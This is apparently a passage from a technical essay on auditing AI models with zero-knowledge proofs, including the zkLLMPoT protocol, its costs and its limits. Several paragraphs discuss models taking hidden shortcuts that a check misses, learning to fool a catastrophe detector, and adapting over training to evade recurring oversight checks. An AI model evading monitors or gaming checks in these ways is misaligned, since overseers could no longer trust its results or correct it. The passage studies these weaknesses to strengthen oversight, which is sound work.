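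A proof that a check was computed correctly is useful only if the check measures what the overseer cares about. In the Google run, a check that counted terms related to shortcuts would have shown a large improvement while the shortcuts became more common, and a zero-knowledge proof of each result would still have been valid.

Even a check that catches every shortcut the reasoning mentions would have become less useful over training. Suppose the model took shortcuts in 10% of its answers at the start of training and 12.6% at the end. Among the answers that passed the check, the share involving an unmentioned shortcut would have risen from 1.2% to 5%.

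*Competing with sampling* describes a similar limit for its catastrophe detector, which a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool. Fresh runs have this weakness too, because an overseer who can't recognise a bad run will count it as a good one.

### Tests chosen after the commitment

The nearest working example is *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proves how a committed model scores on a test without revealing its weights. It is meant for auditors who want to check a company's claims about a model it has trained.

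1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The company commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the company.
4. The company runs the model on the texts and proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights give the score it reports.
5. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and the score is in the acceptable range.

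The company commits before it sees the texts, so it can't train the model to do well on them. The usual score is the model's loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens of a text. With other scoring rules, an auditor can compare the model's loss on texts about two groups of people, or measure the probability it assigns to a set of refusals to harmful requests.

One of these rules is useful for detecting plagiarism. If a model typically gives each token of a novel a probability of about 5% (a loss of 3.0), but gives each token of one chapter about 95% (a loss of 0.05), it has probably memorised that chapter. The auditor can learn this without seeing the weights or any random bits. However, the auditor has to suspect the right chapter, and a model that has memorised a chapter may not have copied from it in a given answer.

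zkLLMPoT doesn't generate any text. It scores texts that the auditor supplies, so it involves no random choice of tokens and can't show what happened in a particular run. A high probability for the auditor's refusals also doesn't guarantee that the model would refuse when it writes freely. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety.

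For a text of 512 tokens, the reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The proving times are sums of separate measurements of each type of operation on synthetic data, rather than timings of complete proofs. An earlier system called Kaizen, which proves the training process, needs 882 seconds for a single training step of an image model with 10 million parameters.

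Large audits would still be slow. At 131 seconds per text, proving the 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 3,000 texts one at a time would take a GPU about four and a half days. Even if the model did well on all of them, the audit would only support the same 0.1% limit as 3,000 fresh runs.

An auditor can prevent a company from preparing for one test by choosing the texts late, but over many rounds of training, a model can still adapt to the kinds of tests it regularly faces. An overseer could reserve some checks for audits and never use their results to reward or penalize the model. Training would then not directly push the model to evade those checks, though models could still come to evade them if people kept discarding the ones that failed.
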